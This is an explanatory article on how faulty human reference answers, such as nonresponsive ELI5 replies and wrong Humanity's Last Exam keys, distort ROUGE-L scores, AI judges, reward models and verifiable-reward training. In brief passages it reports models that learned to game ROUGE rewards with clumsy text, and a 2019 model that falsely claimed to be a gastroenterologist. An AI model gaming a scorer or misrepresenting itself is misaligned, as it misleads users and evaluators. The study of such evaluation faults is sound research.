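# Human reference answers that do not answer the question, and what metrics, AI judges and reward models learn from them

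## How a reference answer becomes a score or a reward

A reference answer is the answer that a dataset stores as the correct response to a question, or as an example of a good one. Researchers also call it the gold answer or, in a benchmark (a standard test for AI models), the answer key. Developers use reference answers to train and evaluate language models. People write or choose many of these answers, and some are wrong or do not answer the question at all. How much harm this does depends on how a program uses the stored answer to compute a score or reward.

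In an invented example, a customer asks a shop with a thirty-day return limit, "How many days do I have to return the kettle?" "You can return the kettle within thirty days" is a direct answer, and "You can return the kettle within ninety days" is a wrong one. The dataset's reference answer, typed by a shop assistant, is "You can return the kettle to any of our shops," which is true but doesn't tell the customer the deadline.

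The assistant's reply is a nonresponsive answer, meaning that it does not give what the question asked for, whether or not its statements are true. A wrong answer addresses the question but gets it wrong. A fact-checker who looked up the shop's policy would catch the wrong answer, "ninety days", but pass the assistant's reply, because only someone who reads the reply against the question will see what is missing.

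### Answers that do not answer

A nonresponsive answer can be irrelevant to the question ("Our kettles have a two-year guarantee") or partial ("More than two weeks", which narrows the possibilities but doesn't settle the question). A deflecting answer starts on the subject and then moves to a different point, as the assistant's reply moves from when to where. A refusing answer openly withholds the information, and an empty one ("Thanks for getting in touch!") contains none. An honest "I don't know" is also nonresponsive, though it may be the best reply the speaker has.

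Some schemes are finer, such as the nine labels that programs had to assign to politicians' interview replies in *SemEval-2026 Task 6*, a public competition run by Thomas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026). One label is "implicit", which *CLaC at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026), an entry in that competition, defines as giving the requested information without stating it in the expected form. "You bought it on 1 May, so bring it back by the 31st" is implicit, and it counts as responsive here because it tells the customer the deadline.

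Thomas and colleagues had three people label the same 317 question-and-answer pairs and measured their agreement with Fleiss's kappa, on which 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect. Kappa was 0.97 for distinguishing clear replies from clear non-replies, but between 0.65 and 0.71 for distinguishing either from "ambivalent" replies, which include partial, vague and deflecting ones. Any count of nonresponsive answers therefore depends somewhat on how ambivalent replies are classified.

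A reply can be responsive even if it looks nonresponsive. Suppose the kettle came from a clearance sale and the shop will not take it back. The customer's question then falsely presupposes that the kettle can be returned, so no number of days is a true answer. "You can't return it, because clearance sales are final" denies that presupposition. Logicians call this a corrective answer, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Questions*, most of them do not count it as a direct answer. It is still responsive in the sense used here, because it gives the customer all there is to know about the deadline.

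Yu, Min and colleagues (2022), in *CREPE*, take the same view of questions posted on Reddit. One of their examples asks how anything can move if every action has an equal and opposite reaction. They argue that the best response is to explain that the two forces act on different objects and so do not cancel. They follow the computer scientist Jerrold Kaplan, who in 1978 called such a reply a "corrective indirect response". A grader who marked down every reply that lacked the expected kind of answer would penalize these corrections, even though models should make them more often. Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, found that reasoning models still leave 26 to 42% of false presuppositions unchallenged.

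Courts have long had to deal with answers that are true but nonresponsive. At a bankruptcy hearing in 1966, a lawyer asked the film producer Samuel Bronston whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. Bronston replied, "The company had an account there for about six months, in Zurich." This was true, but he left out the personal account he had held in Geneva for nearly five years. A jury convicted him of perjury, and in 1973 the US Supreme Court unanimously reversed the conviction. Chief Justice Burger, writing for the Court, contrasted Bronston's reply with that of a witness who has entered a store fifty times but answers "five" when asked how many times. The answer "five" is responsive, so a court can test it against the question and find it false, which it could not do with Bronston's reply.

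The Court's remedy was for the lawyer to notice the gap and ask again, but a program that grades a model's answer against a stored one has no step for a follow-up question.

### Where reference answers come from

Dataset makers pay people to write some reference answers and take others from forums. Yu and colleagues, for example, gave their annotators the most upvoted comment under each question, reasoning that popular comments are likely to be correct. But forum comments often don't answer the question. Other reference answers are texts written for another purpose, such as the one-line summary a Reddit user adds to a long post. For hard technical questions, dataset makers turn to experts.

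Different sources of reference answers are likely to fail in different ways. Someone who writes answers for pay may misread the question or hurry. A forum user is talking to another person and may prefer to joke, advise or argue. The writer of an existing text never saw the question that a dataset later attached to it. Experts usually address the question, so their failures are more likely to be wrong answers than nonresponsive ones.

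### Reference-based metrics

The oldest of the four routes from a stored answer to a number is the reference-based metric, an automatic score of how closely a model's text matches the reference. A standard example is ROUGE-L, which Lin introduced in *ROUGE* in 2004 to grade summaries. A program first finds the longest common subsequence: the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If the reference has m words, the model's response has n words and the common subsequence has L words, then

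recall R = L / m

precision P = L / n

ROUGE-L = (1 + β²)RP / (R + β²P)

The number β sets how much recall counts relative to precision. With β = 1 they count equally, and the formula reduces to 2L / (m + n).

The shop assistant's reply has ten words. Here is how four responses score against it.

| Response | Words | Words in common | Recall | Precision | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| You can take the kettle back to any of our shops | 11 | 9 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
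| You can return the kettle within thirty days | 8 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| You can return the kettle within ninety days | 8 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| Thirty days | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The paraphrase of the useless reply scores much higher than the other answers. The right answer and the wrong answer tie because neither number appears in the reference, and the shortest correct answer scores zero. Lin notes that the Document Understanding Conference, a series of summarization contests, set β so high that only recall counted. The ranking would be the same with that setting.

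The bad reference is only part of the problem, because word overlap is a crude measure even with a perfect reference. If the direct answer were the reference, "ninety days" would score 0.88, since it differs by a single word, while "Thirty days" would score only 0.40. The bad reference does cause the reversal at the top of the table, because the paraphrase would then drop from 0.86 to 0.42.

Adding a second reference only partly helps. Lin's basic rule for several references is to keep the highest of the separate scores. A good reference alongside the bad one would raise the direct answer's score to 1, but the paraphrase would keep its 0.86.

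### AI judges

An AI judge is a language model that a developer prompts to grade answers, a practice often called LLM-as-a-judge. The prompt contains the question, the response and sometimes a reference answer. Some judges score a single response, and others pick the better of two. Because the judge is a language model, it can recognize that "thirty days" and "a month or so" are close in meaning though they share no words.

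*Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) prints a typical prompt for a judge that is given a reference. The prompt has slots for a question, the false presupposition in it, the correct information and the response to be scored. The judge must output 1 if the response corrects the presupposition and 0 if it accepts it. The prompt includes no instruction to check the "correct information". That is sensible when the information is correct, because the judge may not know the subject.

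If a judge is given a nonresponsive reference, such as the shop assistant's reply, it could follow its prompt and mark "thirty days" as a mismatch. Or it could disregard the reference because it doesn't answer the question, and rely on what it learned in training, which is unlikely to include this shop's returns policy. If the developer leaves out the reference, the bad answer can't affect the score, but the judge has no way to determine whether the correct answer is thirty days or ninety.

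### Reward models

A reward model gives any response a number without looking up a stored answer. Developers train it on preference data, which are pairs of responses to the same prompt, labeled to show which response a person chose and which they rejected. They then train another language model, the policy, to produce responses that get high numbers from the reward model.

Reference answers can enter this process as one of the two responses. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) had people compare pairs of summaries drawn from the dataset's human-written references and the outputs of several models. The label is also a kind of stored human answer to the question of which response is better, and it can be wrong even when neither response is a reference answer.

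The usual way to get from choices to numbers is a formula for paired comparisons that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write r(x, a) for the score of response a to prompt x. The probability that a person prefers a to b depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(a over b) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores mean a 50% chance. A lead of 1 means 73%, and a lead of 2 means 88%. Training adjusts the model to make the following loss as small as possible on average over all the pairs:

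loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

Suppose a half-trained reward model gives "thirty days" a score of 1 and "any of our shops" a score of 0. If the person chose "thirty days", the loss is 0.31. If the person was in a hurry and chose "any of our shops", the loss is 1.31. Training changes the gap between the scores in proportion to the probability the model had assigned to the answer the person didn't choose. That probability is 0.73 for the mistaken label and 0.27 for the correct one, so one mistake undoes the effect of more than two correct labels. This ratio grows as the model gets better.

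Mistakes partly cancel over many labels. If 30% of people choose the shops, the loss is lowest when "thirty days" scores higher by log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The order is still right, but the gap is smaller than it should be. At 50% the gap vanishes, and past that point the reward model learns to give the higher score to the reply that does not answer. The error rate for a whole dataset is a poor guide to this, because it can be modest even when most labels for one type of question are wrong.

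Stiennon and colleagues shifted the reward model's final scores so that the reference summaries averaged zero. This doesn't change how responses rank, but it means that a positive score marks a summary the reward model rates above the average human reference. When training the policy, they also subtracted a penalty for drifting from the starting model, in part to keep the policy from writing text unlike what the reward model was trained on.

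### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

Developers can do without a learned score where answers are easy to check, as in mathematics and programming. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) describes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the policy produces several responses to a question. A program extracts the final answer from each response and compares it with the answer key, or runs the response's code against a set of tests. A response gets a reward of 1 if it matches the key or passes the tests, and 0 otherwise. Training then raises the probability of responses that score above the average for that question.

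Suppose the reference answer to the kettle question is "any of our shops". A response that ends in "thirty days" then earns 0. If every response in the group ends that way, all the rewards equal the group average, so the policy learns nothing from the question and some computing time is wasted. If one response in eight mentions the shops, it earns 1, and training pushes the policy towards it. The damage therefore depends on whether the policy ever produces a response that matches the faulty reference answer.

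The effect of faulty reference answers on a policy also depends on how the faults are distributed. Gupta and Joshi call an error random if, given whether the response is right, it is unrelated to other features of the question and response, and systematic if it depends on some property of the response. Typos scattered through an answer key are close to random, so they give a policy no pattern to learn. If the assistant answered every question about returns by naming the shops, the errors would be systematic, and the policy could learn to do the same.

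### One job under two names

Metrics and reward models have separate literatures, but Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, argues that they do the same job, which is to score the quality of generated text. Developers use a metric's score to report on a model and a reward model's score to train it. Before reward models trained on preferences became common, researchers also used ROUGE, and the similar translation metric BLEU, directly as rewards, and the models learned to write clumsy text that scored well.

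Newer scorers have subtler faults. They may give an answer a higher score for being longer, more confident in tone or more polished in style, whatever its content. Gehrmann finds the same types of fault in metrics and reward models, but researchers in the two fields seem to make little use of each other's work. In Gehrmann's count, less than 10% of the papers they cited came from the other field.

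Gehrmann cites Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, and does not conclude that one tool should serve for both training and evaluation. Faulty references are another reason to keep the two separate. If the shop trained its chatbot on the assistant's replies and then tested it against more of them, its scores would rise even though its answers still didn't tell customers how many days they had.

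## Forum and encyclopedia answers that miss the question

Some questions, such as "Why do birds sing in the morning?", take a paragraph to answer. Researchers have collected such answers in at least three ways, and the share that fail to answer the question varies considerably by method.

For *ELI5*, Fan, Jernite and colleagues (2019) collected about 272,000 questions from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The reference answer is the reply with the highest score, meaning upvotes minus downvotes. They required a score of at least two, so that someone besides the writer had upvoted the reply.

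Natural Questions uses queries that people typed into Google. For each one, annotators looked at a Wikipedia article and marked the paragraph that answered the query, if there was one.

The third set comes from OpenAI. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) paid people to answer questions, mostly from ELI5, by searching the web and writing from the pages they found. They then trained a model, also called WebGPT, on about 6,000 of these demonstrations.

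### How often the answers miss

Xu, Li and Choi (2022), in *How Do We Answer Complex Questions*, had crowdworkers check 1,591 answers. People wrote 1,398 of these (1,035 from ELI5, 263 from Natural Questions and 100 from the WebGPT demonstrations), and a language model wrote the other 193.

A question and its answer counted as a valid pair if the question made sense and asked only one thing, and the answer addressed it properly without rejecting something the question presupposed. Three people judged each pair. A pair was valid if all three accepted it, and a fourth person decided if only two did. Fleiss's kappa for the first three votes was 0.51, about halfway between chance and perfect agreement, and it rose to 0.70 after the extra votes.

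| Reason a pair was invalid | Natural Questions | ELI5 | WebGPT demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| No valid answer | 15% | 10% | 1% |
| Question makes no sense | 3% | 1% | 0% |
| More than one question | 9% | 4% | 1% |
| Answer rejects a presupposition | 2% | 10% | 0% |
| Total invalid | 23% | 19% | 2% |

The first row comes closest to a rate of nonresponsive answers. The total is higher because it includes pairs in which the question itself is faulty. For example, the Natural Questions query "what is a limpet and where does it live" asks two things, so the pair fails even if the paragraph answers both. Annotators could also give several reasons for one pair, so the four reasons for Natural Questions add up to 29%, more than the total of 23%.

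The 10% of ELI5 answers that reject a presupposition are corrective answers, so they should not count as nonresponsive either. For example, one user asked why people can handle spicier food as they get older. The answerer questioned the premise, saying that children in cultures where spicy food is common eat it without trouble. Counting corrective answers with the 10% that have no valid answer would nearly double ELI5's apparent failure rate.

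Answers that reject a question's presupposition are hard to distinguish from those marked "no valid answer", though. The annotators' instructions gave "Why can't we tickle ourselves?" as an example of a question with no valid answer. The Reddit user had replied that they could, and wondered whether they were a mutant, which also denies the premise, if only as a joke. Even after the extra votes, agreement (kappa) was only 0.33 for rejected presuppositions, compared with 0.60 for "no valid answer".

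Some of the replies in the first row may also answer the question. In another of Xu and colleagues' examples, someone asks how drinking alcohol affects your ability to lose weight. The reply explains that alcohol is full of calories and compares three shots to a burger. Most readers would infer that drinking makes it harder to lose weight, so the reply arguably answers the question implicitly.

Other features of the study push the rate down. Xu and colleagues dropped answers with fewer than three sentences or more than fifteen, which removed 42% of their ELI5 sample. Some of the clearest failures are very short replies. Fan, Jernite and colleagues print an example in which a user asked what it would be like to fly through Jupiter in a spaceship that could withstand the pressure. The reply recommends a novel by Arthur C. Clarke, which "explains this far better than I could". Another user asked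 why their vision sometimes went white for a moment, and the top answer told them to see a doctor. Both replies are two sentences long, so Xu and colleagues would have excluded them.

Fan, Jernite and colleagues had earlier checked 500 random pairs themselves, using supporting web pages, and judged that 94.5% of the reference answers fully addressed the question. The remaining 5.5% is about half the rate that Xu and colleagues later found. Xu and colleagues used a stricter test, in which three people had to accept a pair. Given both results, it seems fair to estimate that between one in twenty and one in ten reference answers don't fully address the question.

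The 15% for Natural Questions applies only to its harder questions. Xu and colleagues used a classifier to find queries that needed an explanation, such as one about the difference between cheddar and American cheese. The classifier selected about a tenth of the queries that had paragraph answers. It left out questions like "when did the temperance movement begin in the united states", which a Wikipedia paragraph is more likely to answer.

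### Why the rates differ

When Xu and colleagues read the failures, they found that Wikipedia paragraphs, whose writers never saw the query, often answer a complex question only in part. This is unsurprising for comparisons, since an article about one thing may contain little about the other. Paragraphs that do answer the question can still be roundabout. The reference paragraph on the difference between purple and violet explains it in the second sentence, then moves on to purple's associations with royalty, magic and seduction.

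Reddit users read the question, but even in valid ELI5 answers, Xu and colleagues classed 10% of sentences as miscellaneous, such as complaints about other replies or pointers to another forum. They found no such sentences in the WebGPT demonstrations.

Nakano and colleagues took care with their demonstrators, most of whom had at least an undergraduate degree. The researchers gave them a paid trial of a few hours and checked their work by hand during it. They instructed the demonstrators to write relevant answers and paid them by the hour, so the demonstrators gained nothing by rushing. An answer took about fifteen minutes on average.

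Most of the questions came from ELI5 in both cases, so a difference in subject matter is unlikely to explain the fall from 10% to 1%. However, the demonstrators could skip a question as nonsensical or controversial, which gave them an advantage over a dataset built from existing replies. The 1% is also only one answer out of 100, so the true rate could easily be a few times higher.

The demonstrators' zero for rejected presuppositions is less reassuring. Reddit users challenged the premise in a tenth of their answers, but the demonstrators never did in this sample, even though their questions came from the same forum. They may have skipped the strange questions or searched for pages that agreed with the premise. Nakano and colleagues report that the model they trained usually accepted a question's implicit assumptions. The demonstrations may be part of the reason, though nobody seems to have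 tested this.

### What ROUGE-L measures on these answers

References that do answer the question also contain a lot of other material. Six linguistics students labeled the role of every sentence in 640 of the valid human answers. Xu and colleagues say around half of the sentences do something other than answer directly, though their detailed figures are 42% in ELI5, 44% in Natural Questions and 37% in the WebGPT demonstrations. Nearly all of this other material in Natural Questions is background, while ELI5 has more examples.

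Background and examples can help a reader, but ROUGE-L, the word-overlap metric, gives as much credit for matching them as for matching the answer itself. In *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*, Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021) built a system that led the public ranking for ELI5. To find out what its score meant, they also scored two texts that did not answer the question. One was the question copied out five times, and the other was a random training-set answer to a different question.

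| Text scored | ROUGE-L, validation questions | ROUGE-L, test questions |
|---|---|---|
| Random answer to another question | 16.2 | 15.5 |
| The question, copied five times | 20.0 | 16.9 |
| RAG | 16.1 | 14.1 |
| BART + DPR | 18.5 | 17.4 |
| Krishna and colleagues' system | 24.4 | 23.2 |
| Longest human answer, scored against the others | 21.2 | not available |

RAG and BART + DPR, both serious systems of the time, looked up Wikipedia passages before writing. Copying the question scored higher than RAG, as did giving an answer to a different question. On the validation questions, copying also scored higher than BART + DPR and almost as high as the human answers.

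The ranking at the top of the table is also wrong. When Krishna and colleagues showed people their system's answer next to the longest human one, 68% preferred the human answer, 14% preferred the system's, and the rest were undecided. The metric had ranked the system's answers above the human ones. Xu and colleagues later found the same reversal in their study, which used 193 answers from this system. Annotators found no valid answer in 39% of them, yet the 193 answers scored 23.2 on ROUGE-L, while human answers to the same questions scored 21.3.

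Nonresponsive references explain little of this. The validation questions had about twelve human answers each, and the program kept the best match, so most questions would have had several good references. The larger problem is that good answers to an open question can share few words with each other, and any long text on the subject will share some words with them. Even with cleaner references, the copied question would probably still have received a respectable score.

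Training directly on the references had a more visible effect. Fan, Jernite and colleagues asked one of their 2019 models about the benefits of a city being its own county. After some rambling, it offered a link to an article that "explains it better than I can", much like the human reply about Jupiter, and suggested that someone else might give a better answer. Another answer, about rumbling stomachs, ended with the model claiming to be a gastroenterologist. These models were weak by later standards, but they had learned to imitate forum replies, including the ways people avoid answering.

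### Upvotes as preference labels

Forums also supply free preference data, because many questions have several replies and votes show which ones readers preferred. In ELI5, 63% of questions have at least one other answer that meets the minimum score. A developer can pair two replies to the same question, label the one with more upvotes as chosen and the other as rejected, and train a reward model on the pairs.

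Rosset, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform Question Answering*, did this with 905,000 posts from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. Instead of the Bradley-Terry loss they used a margin loss:

loss = max(0, λ − [f(chosen) − f(rejected)])

Here f is the reward model's score, and λ is the lead the chosen answer should have, set to the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of votes. If the chosen answer has 100 upvotes and the other has 10, λ is 1, and the pair stops affecting training once the chosen answer leads by 1. An answer with far more votes therefore has to score much higher.

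Votes are a noisy guide to quality. Rosset and colleagues note that a reply's position on the page affects how many votes it gets, and that replies with many votes tend to attract more. They also found that a reward model trained on upvotes alone was poor at picking out answers to the question asked. They took questions from ELI5, mixed each one's real answers with about 43 answers to related questions, and had the model rank them all. It scored 11.1 on mean reciprocal rank, a ranking score with a maximum of 100. A public reward model with about thirty times as many parameters, also trained on Stack Exchange, scored 8.3.

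The likely reason is that nearly every reply under a question has something to do with it. Training data built only from votes doesn't include answers to other questions, so a model can do well in training by learning what popular replies look like, without taking the question into account. Rosset and colleagues added pairs in which the rejected answer came from a related question. They sampled these answers in proportion to their upvotes, so they were as long and polished as popular answers usually are and differed mainly in relevance. The ranking score rose from 11.1 to 54.5.

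This fixed only one part of the problem. Recognizing an answer to a different question is easier than telling a full answer from a partial one. Rosset and colleagues also tested their models on paid annotators' choices between pairs of answers in the WebGPT project. The model trained on votes agreed with the annotators 51.1% of the time, little better than chance. Adding the off-topic pairs raised agreement to 55.7%, still below the 56.7% achieved by simply picking the longer answer.

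### Paying for better labels

Annotators in the WebGPT project had more guidance than Reddit voters. Nakano and colleagues asked them to compare two answers to a question using criteria listed in rough order of priority, with unsupported information first and whether the answer addressed the core question second. Annotators agreed with each other on 73% of comparisons, so these labels were noisy too.

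The reward model trained on about 16,000 such comparisons. For each question, the best version of WebGPT wrote 64 answers and the reward model picked one. People preferred that answer to the human demonstrator's 56% of the time, counting a tie as half. Nakano and colleagues took this as a sign that the human comparisons were essential, since a model that only imitated its demonstrators would probably not beat them.

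Judges preferred WebGPT's answer to the top-voted Reddit answer 69% of the time. Earlier the same year, Krishna and colleagues' system was preferred 23% of the time in the same kind of comparison. The 69% does not measure how often Reddit answers fail, and Nakano and colleagues trusted their comparison with demonstrators more. They had removed WebGPT's citations and hired new judges with only brief instructions, but the judges could still tell from the style which answer came from Reddit. The judges were also told to ignore links, which some Reddit answers relied on. People use ELI5 to get original, simple explanations, which the project did not aim to produce. But Nakano and colleagues add that many questions on the forum only ever get a few "low-effort answers".

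Still, by the end of 2021 a model could write answers that people usually preferred to the references. A metric that rewards similarity to those references would then push the model towards worse answers.

### References checked by experts

ELI5 has remained in use for training. *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (2025) took 10,444 training questions and their reference responses from it. The paper also used Alpaca, a set of instructions and responses written by an AI model, in a version already cleaned of empty responses and made-up answers. It describes sampling ELI5 but not cleaning it. If the rates above hold for that sample, between 500 and 1,000 of its references do not properly answer the question.

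Fan, Ling and colleagues (2026) took more care over reference answers in *LFQA-E*, a benchmark that tests how well automatic scorers can pick the better of two long answers when given a reference. The English part uses recent questions from ELI5, and the Chinese part uses exam questions. For ELI5 they again started from the top-ranked reply, but two annotators with relevant expertise checked whether it covered everything needed to answer the question. If either said no, they discarded it. The annotators' agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.78.

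The scorers did not do well even with these references. On the English part, human experts' choices matched the benchmark's labels 83.3% of the time. ROUGE's matched 55.5% of the time, and those of two standard reward models matched 54.4% and 56.0%. The best scorer in the main comparison, a small model trained as a judge, reached 66.8%. Across both languages, GPT-5, a 2025 model, scored 62.5%, compared with 79.9% for humans, though newer judges may do better.

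Part of the gap comes from ties, which the benchmark allows but AI judges hardly ever declare. The best judge tested recognized only 9.2% of the ties in English. But when Fan, Ling and colleagues read the judges' reasoning, they found that most errors came from missing the key points or failing to mark an answer down for irrelevant or incorrect material. A judge that makes these errors will tend to overrate an answer that stays on topic without answering the question.

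A reference that has been checked for completeness can still accept a false premise. One question in the benchmark asks why the pain of kidney stones doesn't get worse when you drink more. The reference explains that the fluid helps to push the stone out. One Reddit user replied "It does", then complained about medical staff who misunderstand the pain, and the annotators ranked this below a reply closer to the reference. Most of the reply is off topic, but "It does" rejects the question's premise, and if that is right, the asker needed to know. The annotators were told to look for information that a response shared with the reference, so they could also have ranked a well-argued correction lower.

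## Expert answer keys that are wrong: Humanity's Last Exam

Experts' answers usually address the question, but they can be wrong. The best-documented case is Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a benchmark of 2,500 questions in mathematics, the sciences and the humanities. The research nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the training-data company Scale AI released it in early 2025 because leading models already scored above 90% on older tests.

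Most of the questions have a number, a name or a short phrase as the answer, and the rest are multiple choice. An AI judge compares the model's final answer with the key. *ODSA* (2026), a paper that tests models on some of these questions, calls this comparison simple because the judge never has to solve the problem. For the same reason, the judge is unlikely to notice when the key is wrong.

### Collection and review

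To collect questions for *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions, $500 for each of the next 500, and coauthorship of the paper to anyone whose question they accepted. Each contributor supplied a question, an answer and a rationale (a worked explanation of the answer).

Before any reviewer saw a question, a program tested it on several leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and o1. A question went on to review only if every model got it wrong, except that one model could be right on a multiple-choice question, since it might have guessed.

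Contributors made over 70,000 attempts, which produced about 13,000 questions that the models failed. Reviewers with graduate degrees commented on and rated these questions, and the organizers and a second group of reviewers chose the final set. But the reviewers didn't have to verify a rationale if doing so would take more than five minutes, which is often too little time to check the answer to a question that is supposed to be hard for specialists. The accuracy of the answer key therefore depended mostly on the contributors, who could gain money and authorship from questions that models failed.

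### How the filter concentrates errors

The filter treats a model's failure as a sign that the question is hard. But a model is also marked wrong when it gives the right answer and the key is wrong.

Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions, and 5% of the answer keys are wrong. Models miss 20% of the 950 questions with correct keys, which is 190, and all 50 of those with wrong keys. The filter keeps only the 240 questions that models miss, so the share with wrong keys rises from 5% to about 21% without any new errors.

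In general, if w is the share of submitted keys that are wrong and m is the share of sound questions that models miss, then

share of surviving keys that are wrong = w / (w + (1 − w)m)

With w fixed at 5%, the result depends on how good the models are.

| Sound questions that models miss | Surviving keys that are wrong |
|---|---|
| 50% | 10% |
| 20% | 21% |
| 10% | 34% |
| 5% | 51% |

Stronger models filter out more questions, and a larger share of those that remain have wrong keys. The share of ambiguous questions also grows, because a model can give one reasonable answer while the key contains another.

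The calculation assumes that models never match a wrong key. They sometimes will, by guessing on a multiple-choice question or by making the same mistake as the contributor, and the filter then removes the question. The wrong keys that remain therefore mostly differ from the models' answers, so auditors can use these differences to find suspect items.

Based on HLE's own figures, many of its answer keys could be wrong even if few contributors made mistakes. Only about 13,000 of the 70,000 attempts to submit a question, or 19%, stumped the models. If every attempt with a wrong key was among them, a 3% error rate at submission would have been enough to make 16% of the surviving keys wrong. This estimate is rough because the 70,000 attempts include several versions of some questions and reviewers later rejected most of the 13,000. Rewording may also have added to the problem, because a contributor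 who kept editing a question until the models failed could easily have ended up with an ambiguous one.

### What the audits found

FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search scientific literature, noticed errors while testing them on HLE's chemistry and biology questions. It had experts check the answers and rationales of the text-only questions, with help from its own software. In July 2025 it reported that 29% (±3.7 points) of the answers directly conflicted with peer-reviewed research. FutureHouse blamed the incentives used to collect the questions. It also released a smaller set of questions that passed its checks, as The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reported.

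Phan and colleagues responded in a revised version of their paper. They had already run two audits, in which students from leading US universities fully solved samples of 200 questions. After the first, they removed or rewrote the types of questions that had caused problems. They estimated from the second that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the answers in the public set. A new review of biology, chemistry and health questions, prompted by FutureHouse's work, found a disagreement rate of about 18% in those subjects.

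Part of the gap between 18% and 29% comes from the method. Phan and colleagues used several reviewers per question, and sometimes one knew of a decades-old paper that confirmed an answer the others doubted. Their rate would have been 25% if one dissenting expert had been enough to flag a question. They also point out that some answers come from contributors' own laboratory work, and that some multiple-choice questions ask only for the most plausible option. These are reasonable objections to checking answers against the literature, but when the only evidence for an answer is a contributor's unpublished experience, an outsider can't easily tell whether the answer is wrong.

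An independent check of the physics questions found a similar error rate. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), a study of models' physics reasoning, closely reviewed 99 text-only questions that needed several steps of reasoning and a short exact answer. In 16 of them, the reference answer was incorrect or physically impossible.

The largest audit, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), covered all 2,500 items. Outside experts judged each question, answer and rationale, and several models attempted each question up to eight times. In-house experts then made the final decision, accepting 668 items unchanged. For items that looked repairable, two teams of experts independently proposed corrections, models suggested others, and in-house experts chose or combined them. This produced 1,143 revised items. The remaining 689 are still uncertain.

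Not all of the 1,143 revised items have wrong keys, because some needed changes only to the rationale, which isn't used in grading. The scores that Zhai and colleagues report allow a better estimate. Correcting the faulty questions and answers raised GPT-5.2's accuracy by 38.0 points on the edited items and by 9.95 points on all the text-only items. Apart from chance variation, the whole gain must come from the edited items, so they make up about 26% of the text-only items. Most of the other models' scores imply the same share. Some edits only fixed notation, which would lower the share of wrong keys, but the uncertain items could raise it. Given all these audits, it seems fair to estimate that 15% to 25% of HLE's items have faults that could affect a score.

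HLE's makers have since released HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 questions, half testing reasoning and half testing knowledge. They cleaned and refined the original questions with input from research communities, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, which gives no error rate for the new set. Other researchers use the questions that Zhai and colleagues accepted unchanged. *ODSA*, for example, draws its 50 questions from the 575 of these that have no images.

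### Wrong answers and bad questions

Zhai and colleagues labeled the question, answer and rationale separately for the 1,832 items that they did not accept immediately. Most of the questions were valid, but only about half of the answers were, so where experts could reach a verdict, the usual fault was a wrong answer to a valid question. In mathematics and in biology and medicine, over 92% of the questions were valid, but 37% of the mathematics answers and 38% of the biology and medicine answers were wrong.

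They also classified the faulty answers in revised items. Between 71% (chemistry) and 97% (biology and medicine) were incorrect, and the rest were incomplete, vague or badly formatted. The incomplete and vague answers are the closest HLE comes to nonresponsive ones, and they are only a small part of its problem.

One wrong key placed the damage that causes a complete oculomotor palsy, a paralysis of eye muscles, in the reticular formation instead of the midbrain. Another was for a question about speculative decoding, in which one model drafts text and a second accepts or rejects each piece. The task was to give the share of the draft that the second model should accept if the two models are identical. The original answer was below 1, because hardware introduces small numerical differences. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 1, which follows from the algorithm. An engineer might defend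 the original answer, so it isn't always clear whether a key is wrong or the question is ambiguous.

Other subjects are harder to assess. Among the items not accepted at once, only 30% of physics questions were clearly valid, as were 22% to 27% of those in engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and miscellaneous subjects. Most of the others were uncertain rather than invalid, because experts disagreed, the question depended on an unstated assumption, or the team lacked the expertise to judge it. Zhai and colleagues also made no repairs in fields where correctness is hard to establish objectively. The count of 689 uncertain items therefore doesn't measure how many questions are unanswerable.

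The physics review suggests that specialists could settle many of them. The researchers found the 16 bad answers and also dropped 11 questions while labeling models' solutions. Some were ill-posed or contradicted themselves, and three were set in imaginary universes whose rules were too loose to determine a single answer.

### Effects on scores

Zhai and colleagues tested leading models from early 2026 on the original and corrected versions. Here are the accuracies of five of them, in percent.

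| Model | All items, original | All items, corrected | Edited items, original | Edited items, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4 | 48.2 | 19.0 | 48.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0 | 46.8 | 20.0 | 50.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4 | 43.3 | 14.4 | 52.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9 | 36.4 | 7.9 | 47.5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9 | 29.0 | 8.3 | 43.1 |

The overall ranking didn't change, but Gemini's lead over GPT-5.2 shrank from 7.1 points to 4.9. On the edited items alone, GPT-5.2 went from behind Gemini to ahead of it. Faulty items also made models look overconfident. GPT-5.2's calibration error, the gap between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy, fell from 63 to 28 on the edited items.

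The corrected items were also easier than the rest. Grok got 43% of them right but only about 24% of the other items, and GPT-5.2 got about 52% and 40%. The difficulty filter should produce this gap, because a correctly keyed question had to be hard to get in, while a wrongly keyed one could get in even if it was easy. Another possible explanation is that models proposed some of the repairs, so the new keys may be biased towards answers that models tend to give.

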